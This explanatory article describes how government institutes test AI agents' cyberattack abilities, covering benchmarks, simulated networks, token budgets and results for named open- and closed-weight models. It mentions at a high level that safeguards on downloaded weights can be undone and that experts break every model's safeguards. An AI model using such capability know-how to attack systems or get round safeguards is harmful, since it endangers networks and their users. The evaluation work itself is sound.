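# How governments test the cybersecurity abilities of open-weight and closed-weight AI agents

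## AI agents, open and closed weights, and the government testers

Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models. Among other skills, these institutes test cyberattack ability by checking whether a model can find a flaw in a program, exploit it, or move through a computer network without human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do much of this work, using simulated systems built for the purpose.

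The government institutes test closed-weight models, which outsiders can use only as a service running on the developer's servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. They give both kinds the same tasks, and much of the policy interest is in how much the results differ.

### One test run, from instruction to score

The institutes usually test agents, which are AI models that work towards a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading what they return. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Testers turn it into an agent by putting it inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, passes back their output and decides when a run ends.

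In an invented task, far easier than any in a real test, the test-maker puts a file of login records from an imaginary shop on an isolated computer. The test-maker's written instruction is to find the day in March with the most failed logins and submit the date. The scaffold sends the model this instruction and a description of two tools. One tool runs a command on the isolated computer, and the other submits a final answer.

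The model outputs a command to list the files in the folder. It cannot run the command itself, so the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The folder contains one file, 40,000 lines long. The model then writes a command to count failed logins per day. The command fails because it assumes the wrong date format, and the scaffold returns the error message in the same way. The model writes a command to display the first five lines of the file, corrects the earlier command and gets a table of 31 daily counts. It submits "14 March". The scaffold ends the run, and a small scoring program compares the answer with the stored one and records a 1 for a match.

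Models read and write text in tokens, which are word fragments of about four characters each in ordinary English. Testers set a token budget, a limit on how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. The login task would use a few thousand tokens. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI's comparison from July 2026, used a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its shorter cyber tasks.

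An attempt is one independent run of a model on one task. A model's output varies from run to run, so an agent may complete a task once and fail it the next time, and a single attempt is weak evidence of its ability. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarizes two years of testing, AISI ran each task ten times per model unless otherwise noted.

Each attempt also leaves a transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. If the test-maker had left the stored answer in the folder by mistake and the agent had copied it, the score would still be 1, and only the transcript would show the copying. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) that, because agents act on their own, a test that checks only the final answer can miss risks in how the agent reached it.

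A score of this kind reflects both the model and its scaffold. On SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering tasks, AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds built by outside developers raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model in a minimal scaffold. That advantage has since appeared to shrink, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark had become too easy to show a difference.

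### Open and closed weights

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training, often hundreds of billions of them. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, and others use the model through a service run by the developer or a licensed host. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. AISI uses "open-source" more strictly, for models whose developers also release the code and training data.

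For a tester, the difference starts with who hosts the model. If the model in the login example were closed, the scaffold would send every message to someone else's server. The developer could update the model between attempts, add filters or close the tester's account. If the developer retired the model, nobody outside the company could repeat the test. A tester can rent an open-weight model from any company that hosts it, or keep a copy and run it on its own machines. The tester can modify that copy, but the developer can't change or withdraw it.

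Everybody else who downloads the model has the same freedom, which is why open weights raise security concerns. A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, block suspicious requests, ban users and repair its safeguards when someone finds a way round them. It can do none of this for a copy running on someone else's computer. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, remains in the downloaded weights, but AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often undo it easily. A developer also cannot take back a release if the model turns out to be more dangerous than it thought, because it can delete only its own copy.

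AISI also lists specific benefits of open-weight models. An organisation can host one privately, so that no data goes back to the provider. It can adapt the model to a particular job, and it pays only for computing. It can also depend on the model, because no provider can change or discontinue it. Certain kinds of safety research need access to the weights, including some of the work of AISI's own Model Transparency team. An open release is risky because it is permanent, but that permanence is also a large part of its usefulness. For example, a hospital that has built a system on a downloaded model wants a guarantee that nobody can withdraw it.

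### Who tests, and on what terms

AISI was founded in 2023 and is part of the British government. By the time of its trends report, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, meaning the most capable models of the day. It can test an open-weight model as soon as the model is available to download. It needs the developer's consent to see a closed model before release, because it has no legal power to compel companies to share models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

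The weakness of that position became clear in the autumn of 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), which drew on Politico and Bloomberg. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. The Trump administration then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". AISI had regained access through diplomacy, and could lose it again.

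The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and insufficient safeguards for irreversible release. In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests, warning that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

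CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's standards agency, and also works through agreements with developers. Its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the addition of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers had often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

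The centre's position in government has since become less clear. News reports now call it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though its earlier evaluations carry the old name. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story that PBS News carried as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), ABC News' version of the story, adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. For people outside government, the last point matters most, because unpublished tests are hard to check or build on.

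In addition to the agreements, the United States has a newer scheme, which grew out of an executive order of June 2026. The order provides for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models and creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to the legal journal Just Security. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the administration settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities in August, but officials did not immediately disclose the metrics or how they would report results. On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Anthropic's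 handling of Mythos 5.1 gives that view some support, because the company appears to have gone along with a White House request.

The European Union has gone further in law. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, demand access to them and fine their providers. The office was also one of three institutions that ran the cybersecurity tests of AI agents in a joint international exercise in 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

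The group that ran that exercise is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026 they completed their first guidance document, which covers how to define a test's purpose, keep results comparable and bring out a model's full ability, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

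These arrangements matter less for open-weight models, at least for permission, because anyone can download the weights once they are public. During the weeks when AISI could not get Mythos 5.1, it could still download the newest open-weight model from China. But unless a developer shares the weights early, a government tester gets them at the same time as everyone else, when it is too late to call off the release. In July, for example, AISI was waiting to test Kimi K3, whose weights were due out at the end of the month.

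### Why governments compare the two

The most capable models in AISI's tests have always been closed. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind. It treats this lag as time to prepare. A new cyber ability tends to appear first in a closed model, where the developer can monitor its use. Defenders with access to that model can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before an open-weight model reaches a similar level. Once one does, people can use the ability without any developer being able to monitor them or cut them off.

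The British government has some evidence that defenders can use the time. The Cabinet Office says two pilots with frontier AI helped find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. The need to do so also looks more urgent than it did a year ago. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing.

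The argument depends on conditions that a measured lag cannot establish. Defenders need access to the leading closed model, but Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, so a water company in Portugal, for example, initially had no time to prepare with it. The closed models' safeguards also have to hold until open-weight models catch up. AISI has found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it has tested, so some misuse may well happen before then. The lag also describes models already released, and AISI says its figure does not predict whether or when open-weight developers will match the April jumps.

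### Ability, safeguards and defended targets

Tests that compare open and closed models mostly measure what a model can do, rather than what its safeguards prevent or what would happen against a target that defends itself. News coverage often confuses the three. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (figuring out what a program does without its source code). Counting those refusals as failures would have understated what the model can do. For the same reason, it helps CAISI to receive closed models with their safeguards turned down.

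To find out what safeguards prevent, testers use a different kind of test, in which experts try to get a protected model to help with something it should refuse. The results can change independently of the model's ability. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as the other's. Safeguards limit how much of a closed model's ability the public can use, but for an open-weight model it is safer to assume that a determined user will get its full ability.

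The hardest question to answer is how much an agent could achieve against a defended target, and the published tests provide the least evidence about it. AISI's simulated networks contain deliberate weaknesses and so far have had no active defenders, defensive software or penalty for setting off an alarm. An agent can make mistakes in one for hours without consequence, whereas someone at a well-run company might notice the agent and shut it out. Tests of an agent working alone also don't cover a skilled human attacker who uses the same model as an assistant, and the two together might do better than either would separately.

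## The tasks: security puzzles, exploit benchmarks and simulated networks

The institutes' real tasks range from puzzles roughly like the login task described earlier, which needed only a handful of commands, to simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. Exploit benchmarks fall between the two. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that testers can compare models. In an exploit benchmark, testers give an agent a known flaw in real software, and the agent has to show how much control over the program it can gain.

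Short tasks are cheap to run and easy to mark, so testers can use dozens or hundreds of them. Long tasks look more like a real attack, but they take months to build, and an institute may have only one or two.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

A capture-the-flag task is a security puzzle with a hidden string of text, the flag. The test-maker sets up a deliberately vulnerable program, website or encrypted file and puts the flag where only someone who has exploited the weakness can read it. The agent gets a short description, any puzzle files and a computer with ordinary security tools. It succeeds if it submits the flag.

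A small program can check the string, which *NYU CTF Bench* (2024), an academic collection of such puzzles, highlights as valuable for testing. In 2023 many evaluations still consisted of questions with graded answers. But according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's methods, AISI committed early to automated tests because it often had only a short time with a new model before release. It commissioned its own puzzles first and adapted public ones later.

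Most of the public puzzles come from competitions for people. *Cybench* (2024) contains 40 tasks from four competitions, including some at professional level. It rates each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in competition. These times are better than guesses, but they come from the fastest of many teams, and an ordinary professional working alone would probably need longer. Cybench also divides each task into subtasks, so a tester can see how far an agent got before it failed. A widely used version of InterCode, an easier set, has 79 puzzles from picoCTF, a competition for school students.

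CAISI's main set, CTF-Archive-Diamond, is newer and larger. It is a public benchmark of 285 difficult challenges from Arizona State University's training platform. Competition servers tend to disappear after the event, which typically lasts a day or two, and *CTF Archive* (Gupta, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes an effort at the university to keep old challenges playable. CAISI reports the percentage of challenges that a model solves. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the best result was 70.5%, for GPT-5.5.

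AISI's suite is private and has 96 tasks. They cover skills such as finding and exploiting flaws, reverse engineering, attacking websites and breaking weak cryptography. AISI sorts them into four levels by the experience a person would typically need:

- technical non-expert: a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst might have
- apprentice: roughly one to three years in cybersecurity
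- practitioner: three to ten years
- expert: ten years or more.

To compare models with older ones, AISI uses a subset of 70 tasks, with 18, 25, 19 and 8 tasks at the four levels. Because the top level, expert, has only eight tasks, reliably solving one more raises a model's expert score by 12.5 percentage points. A gap of that size between two models may therefore reflect a single task.

AISI also gives every task a length in human time, which it uses to estimate time horizons (the length of task that a model can complete with a stated probability). According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Length and level are separate measures, and neither exactly matches how hard a task is for a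 model, because models fail some tasks that people finish quickly and easily complete some that people struggle with.

The suite is also becoming too easy to separate the best models. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a tight token budget, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. A benchmark is saturated once the best models solve nearly everything in it. It can still show that a weaker model is behind, but not which of the leading models is ahead or by how much. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organisation RAND, reached a similar conclusion based on RAND's own tests and suggested that capture-the-flag tasks in general may be close to saturated.

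A high score on puzzles is limited evidence that an agent can carry out a real attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out that even the expert tasks test specific skills in isolation, while a real attack can require dozens of linked steps across many machines. An agent solving a puzzle also knows from the instructions that a weakness exists, so it has reason to keep looking after three hours without success. Someone attacking an ordinary company's server doesn't know this, and may spend a week on a program that has no usable flaw. The agent's work is also finished once it finds the flag, whereas a real attacker has to judge what is worth taking.

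Failure on these tasks is easier to interpret. If a model can't solve apprentice puzzles after a serious attempt to bring out its abilities, it is unlikely to manage a long attack that depends on the same skills. Puzzles that are cheap to run are therefore still useful for identifying models that probably can't carry out such attacks, even though they no longer distinguish between the best models.

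### Exploit benchmarks

Exploit benchmarks use flaws found in real software rather than flaws invented for a competition. An early example is CVE-Bench, named after Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known software flaws. It has 40 critical-severity flaws in web applications, each in an isolated copy that an agent can safely attack. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reports that the best agents exploited up to 13% of them. CAISI now lists both CVE-Bench and Cybench as historical benchmarks, though its charts of ability over time still use older models' scores on them.

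ExploitBench is now the more important test, and both CAISI and AISI have used it. Lee and Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. V8 is a hard target because it runs on billions of devices and Google has spent years adding protections to it, which the benchmark leaves on. Google has repaired all 41 flaws but still offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each.

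For each flaw, the agent gets the source code of the vulnerable version, working copies of the program, a short description and the patch (the change that fixed the flaw). The agent has to build the most powerful exploit it can from the flaw, which somebody else has already found.

Lee and Brumley mainly criticize earlier benchmarks for treating exploitation as pass or fail, and often counting a crash as a pass. Crashing a program is much easier than taking it over, and requires different skills. ExploitBench has 16 capability flags in five tiers, where a flag is an achievement that the grading program can confirm, rather than a hidden string. The table lists the tiers from lowest to highest, with the number of flaws, out of 41, on which three closed-weight models reached each tier in May 2026. The third column gives the highest possible score for an agent that reached that tier and no further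 on every flaw, assuming that all 16 flags apply.

| What the agent has shown | Flags | Highest possible score | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its input reaches the faulty code | 2 | 13% | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| It triggers the flaw | 3 | 31% | 37 | 27 | 5 |
| It gains some control inside V8's protective barrier | 4 | 56% | 35 | 13 | 0 |
| It gains control beyond the barrier | 5 | 88% | 21 | 2 | 0 |
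| It takes over the program | 2 | 100% | 18 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row has two flags, and the higher one is for the most serious outcome, running code of the agent's choosing. Mythos Preview earned it on 18 flaws. GPT-5.5 earned only the lower one in the standard set-up, but it earned the higher one on a single flaw when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's command-line tool. None of the seven other publicly available models they tested got that far. Pass-or-fail scoring would have given all eight public models zero in the standard set-up, hiding the difference between a model that triggered 5 of the flaws and one that triggered 27.

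Grading is automatic and uses no AI judge. An agent can submit as often as it likes within 300 turns, each made up of one round of model output and one tool call. The grading program runs each submission on clean copies of V8 that the agent cannot alter. To earn the flag for a crash, a submission must crash the vulnerable copy and leave the repaired one running normally. For the higher tiers, the program creates a new random value each time, and the submission must use it in a way that would be impossible without the control it is supposed to have gained. It must succeed in all three rounds. These rules stop an agent from earning credit with a memorised or faked answer, but they also deny credit to an exploit that works only some of the time.

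Partial credit makes the results more informative, but it also makes the overall percentage harder to interpret. An agent that triggered all 41 flaws but never gained any control could score up to 31%. An agent that took over the program completely on 13 flaws and made no progress on the other 28 would score about 32%, and it would be far more worrying to a defender. Readers of an ExploitBench score should therefore also check the number of full takeovers, which CAISI and AISI reported separately in their joint test of July 2026.

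The percentage also depends on who calculates it. Lee and Brumley credit a model with a flag if any of three attempts on a flaw earned it, because they want to measure the most the model can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, charts the average share of flags across attempts, which will usually be lower. CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect, AISI's testing software, and turned on automatic reminders to the agent. It reports the share of available flags that a model captured.

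CAISI's results also show why one kind of task can't substitute for another. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on the CTF-Archive puzzles, 70.5% to 65.6%, but Mythos Preview led on ExploitBench, 57.2% to 40.7%.

ExploitBench leaves out the search for the flaw, which is often most of the work, and everything an attacker has to do after gaining control of one program. Because all 41 tasks concern the same piece of software, it also provides little evidence about an agent's skill with other targets, such as industrial equipment or a company's login system. It gives a detailed measure of the skills it does test, but perhaps not for much longer. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it in September, less than four months after the benchmark's paper came out.

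### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the agent has to complete a chain of steps. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 computers in four subnets (separate sections of the network). The agent starts with access to the network and has to reach a protected internal database and steal its sensitive data. The chain has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

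A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Security specialists call such systems operational technology because they run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The agent has to get through ordinary office computers before it can reach the equipment.

Testers usually report two results for a range: how many attempts completed the whole chain, and how many steps the agent reached on average. The average is useful because it can separate models even though most never complete the chain. But steps vary in difficulty. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from The Last Ones, notes that the 32 steps fall into nine milestones. The work includes surveying the network, stealing passwords and working out what an unfamiliar program does. Going from step 4 to step 8 may take an agent much less skill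 than going from step 16 to step 17. An average of 20 steps therefore doesn't mean a model is twice as good as one that averages 10, and step counts from The Last Ones can't be compared directly with those from Cooling Tower.

The steps also come in order, so an agent that can't do step 12 gets no chance to show that it could have done steps 13 to 20. AISI adds that it can't tell from the step count alone why an agent stalled. The agent may have lacked the security skill for that step, or it may have lost track of its plan after many hours of work. The difference matters because a human assistant could easily help with the second problem.

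### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

AISI's first evaluation of Mythos Preview used both puzzles and simulated networks. The model solved expert-level puzzles 73% of the time, averaged over five attempts per task. No model had completed an expert-level puzzle before April 2025, and two years before the evaluation, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

The model was the first to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

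Three complete attempts raised Mythos Preview's average to 22 steps. They account for 96 of the 220 steps it completed across ten attempts. The other seven attempts averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Most of the difference between the two models came from the attempts in which Mythos Preview got past the difficult middle of the chain and finished it. This matters for risk because an attacker who can repeat an attack cares more about an occasional complete success than about the average.

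Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower. AISI reported that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, before its skill with industrial equipment was tested, and warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A checkpoint saved later in the model's development went on to complete the range.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least some small, weakly defended company systems on its own when somebody directs it to and gives it network access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

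### Planted routes and missing defenders

The reason for that caution is that AISI built the ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, with no defenders, defensive software or penalty for setting off alarms, so an agent can try one noisy approach after another until something works.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that The Last Ones also contains an intentional attack path. The designers planted a weakness at every stage to create a complete route, which they need in order to count steps. As in a puzzle, the agent therefore always has some way forward. The range also begins after the attacker has got into the network, so it does not test how an agent would break in from outside.

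All of these features make the ranges easier than a comparable real network, though nobody has measured by how much. A few other features of testing make success harder. AISI used a simple scaffold, and its best models were still making progress when they reached the token limit. RAND also observed one AI model using progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. Separate attempts on a fresh network would miss this effect. An agent might have an easier start in a company that had only half cleaned up after an earlier break-in than it would in a range.

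By the summer of 2026, the lack of defences made the ranges less useful for comparing models, as well as less realistic. UK AISI and CAISI reported that four publicly released closed-weight models had completed The Last Ones by July, and that the two most reliable succeeded in 6 and 7 out of 10 attempts. AISI had predicted in April that undefended ranges would soon stop separating the strongest models. RAND also called for tests with active defenders.

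### Harder tests since August

Testers can make a test more realistic by leaving out the planted flaw. Irregular, a private company that tests AI models, does this in a suite called FrontierCyber. The agent gets current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and a security objective that testers can verify, but no prepared route to it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Leading models score much higher on older benchmarks, so FrontierCyber still leaves room to measure progress.

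AISI took a similar approach to a whole network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes AISI's hardest range so far, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately built route through it. Zero Energy represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that watches individual computers for signs of attack.

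The agent starts on a machine connected to the network, without an account on the company's systems. It must gain administrative control of the research section and prove it by recovering a specific secret that belongs to the administrator. The designers planned no route, so there are no official steps. Success is easy to judge, but the test lacks the main advantage of The Last Ones, a ready-made way to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

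Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". The models formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The median successful attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, much less than an expert's wages for the same period.

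So the April results no longer mark the limit of what agents can do, and the planted route can't explain the new ones. But *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many caveats from AISI. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services for logging in and much else. It also had no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that real companies accumulate, which could make an attack either harder or easier.

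The most awkward caveat is that AISI misconfigured a router in the range. The designers had intended the models to break into the outer machines first, but the mistake let them reach protected internal services without doing so. This gave the range an accidental shortcut, although its main advantage is that it has no planted route. The successful attempts therefore don't show whether the models could have got through the network as designed. The mistake alone isn't reason to dismiss the result, since real networks are full of such mistakes and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range.

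Zero Energy was also only partly defended. Its individual computers had automatic protection, but there was no security team or AI system to investigate an alarm and respond. The median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours with nobody monitoring the network.

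## Tools, prompts and token budgets

Testers choose an agent's tools, its instructions and the limit on how long it may work, so two institutes can give the same model the same puzzle and get different scores. AISI and CAISI at least start from the same software.

### Inspect and the ReAct agent

Inspect is an open-source framework for testing AI models. AISI released it in May 2024 and develops it with Meridian Labs. According to the project's documentation, AISI's *Inspect*, every test has three parts: a dataset with the instructions and correct answers, a solver that produces an answer, and a scorer that marks it. In the login task, the solver would be the model in its scaffold, and the scorer would be the small program that compares the dates.

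Inspect runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated computer where a bad command can't damage anything else. Inspect works with models hosted by more than 20 providers and with weights on the tester's own machines, so a tester can swap a closed-weight model for an open-weight one by changing the model's name in the command that starts the test.

Both institutes use Inspect's ReAct agent, whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting". The agent follows the same loop as in the login task, but the model writes some reasoning before each tool call, then reads the tool's output, called the observation. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

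AISI's *ReAct Agent* gives the default prompt, which is a few sentences long. The prompt instructs the model to explain which tools it will use and how they fit its plan, and to call the submit tool once it has an answer. Models sometimes announce a tool call without making it, so the scaffold replies to any message that lacks a tool call with an instruction to continue or submit. By default the agent can submit only once, but testers can let it continue after a wrong answer.

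AISI uses this agent as the baseline for judging more complicated ones, and says it is surprisingly hard to hand-tune an agent that beats it across a varied set of tasks. The scaffolds that did well on SWE-bench in late 2024, by contrast, only had to handle software engineering.

For its private puzzles, AISI gave the agent five tools, according to its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. The agent could run Python code, run commands in a Linux shell and submit a flag, any number of times. The other two tools, a disassembler and a decompiler, turn a finished program back into a form closer to readable code.

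The same set-up doesn't suit every model equally well. In AISI's analysis of 6,390 transcripts from nine models on 71 puzzles, three of the models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages. These models used part of their budget on reminders to continue, and AISI thought different prompts might have helped. AISI also set the reasoning models to "high" reasoning, but those from one of the two developers used very few of the reasoning tokens available to them.

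Prompts can also affect scores in subjects other than cybersecurity. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt from its developer, Z.ai, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. An identical set-up for every model is easy to describe and repeat, but it can favour the models that fit it. In the 2025 joint exercise, several institutes varied tools, prompts and budgets to see how much these affected the results.

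### When the context window fills

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A window of 200,000 tokens holds roughly two novels' worth of text, but an agent can fill it in an afternoon by running commands and reading their output. In the transcript study, AISI's scaffold ended the attempt when the window was full, even if the agent still had tokens in its budget. Some attempts may therefore have failed because the agent ran out of context rather than because it lacked the skill to finish.

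Testers can now shorten the conversation instead, which is called compaction. AISI's *Compaction* describes several methods, which by default start when the conversation fills 90% of the context window. In one, a model summarizes the task, the discoveries so far and the next steps, and the summary replaces the older messages. Another deletes all but the most recent reasoning and tool outputs. The simplest drops the oldest fifth of the conversation.

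Any of these can lose something the agent needs later, such as a password it found three hours earlier, so Inspect can warn the agent to save important facts to a file first. The scaffold also keeps the full conversation for the transcript, so a tester can check what the agent lost.

Compaction can also work differently for open and closed models. Inspect's recommended setting tries the provider's own compaction service first, but only OpenAI and Anthropic models have one that Inspect can use. For other models, including all open-weight ones, Inspect uses a summary instead. In the main experiments for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI used summaries for every model, starting at 130,000 tokens.

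### What a token budget counts

The budgets in agent tests look enormous because the model processes the whole conversation again at every turn, and Inspect counts the text each time. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens. After 100 turns the conversation is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has processed the early parts almost 100 times, so the total is about 10 million tokens. A limit of 2.5 million would stop the same agent after about 50 turns. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) describes the same pattern in coding agents, whose high cost comes from input rather than output.

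Testers can also limit turns, messages, time or money, but each unit has its own problems. A time limit, for instance, can penalise a model for running on a busy server, so Inspect has a separate limit that excludes most waiting time. AISI's *Setting Limits* explains that when an agent reaches a limit, Inspect scores whatever the agent has produced, nearly always as incorrect.

A score therefore depends on the budget as well as the model's ability. A model that would have found the flag ten minutes later gets the same zero as one that would never have found it. Readers can't tell how much a low score means without knowing the budget, which is often left out. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* surveyed 61 published sources on seven benchmarks, including AISI's cyber tests, and found that 42 of them gave no token budget.

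### The AISI and Irregular study

For a long time, small token budgets seemed to do little harm, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, and extra tokens mostly led to more of the same. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* presented findings from AISI and Irregular that this had changed. "Inference scaling" means improving a model's results by letting it do more computing during a task, without further training.

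AISI and Irregular each ran part of their own private set of cyber tasks on leading models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used some form of compaction so that agents could keep working after filling their context windows.

Larger token budgets helped both older and newer models, but they helped the newer ones more. The newer models could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so testers who stopped at 10 million would have recorded these as tasks the models could not solve.

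AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. The first doubling takes an extra 2 million tokens per attempt, while gaining another 5.4 points beyond 30% would take an extra 50 million. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

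A single long attempt was still fairly cheap. AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, while some of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100. Testing becomes expensive because it requires many tasks and several attempts at each.

AISI and Irregular state three main limits. They tested only cyber tasks. They could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffolds, although models in the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used extra tokens. They ran enough attempts to show that success rises with token budget, but too few to estimate success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data.

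In AISI's later paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, larger token budgets also improved results on difficult mathematics and academic questions. They made almost no difference on a medical benchmark, where the models levelled off early. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. In cyber tasks, an agent can do this by trying an exploit and seeing whether it works.

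The same paper reports results for ten models on 71 of AISI's puzzles, with five attempts at each. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. The newer models solved more puzzles, more reliably and with fewer tokens, so their advantage didn't come simply from running for longer.

### Scaling on a cyber range

Long tasks need even larger budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that none of the tested models completed the cyber range The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. The usual limit for that range is 100 million. A tester who used the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows for short puzzles would have concluded that no model could finish it.

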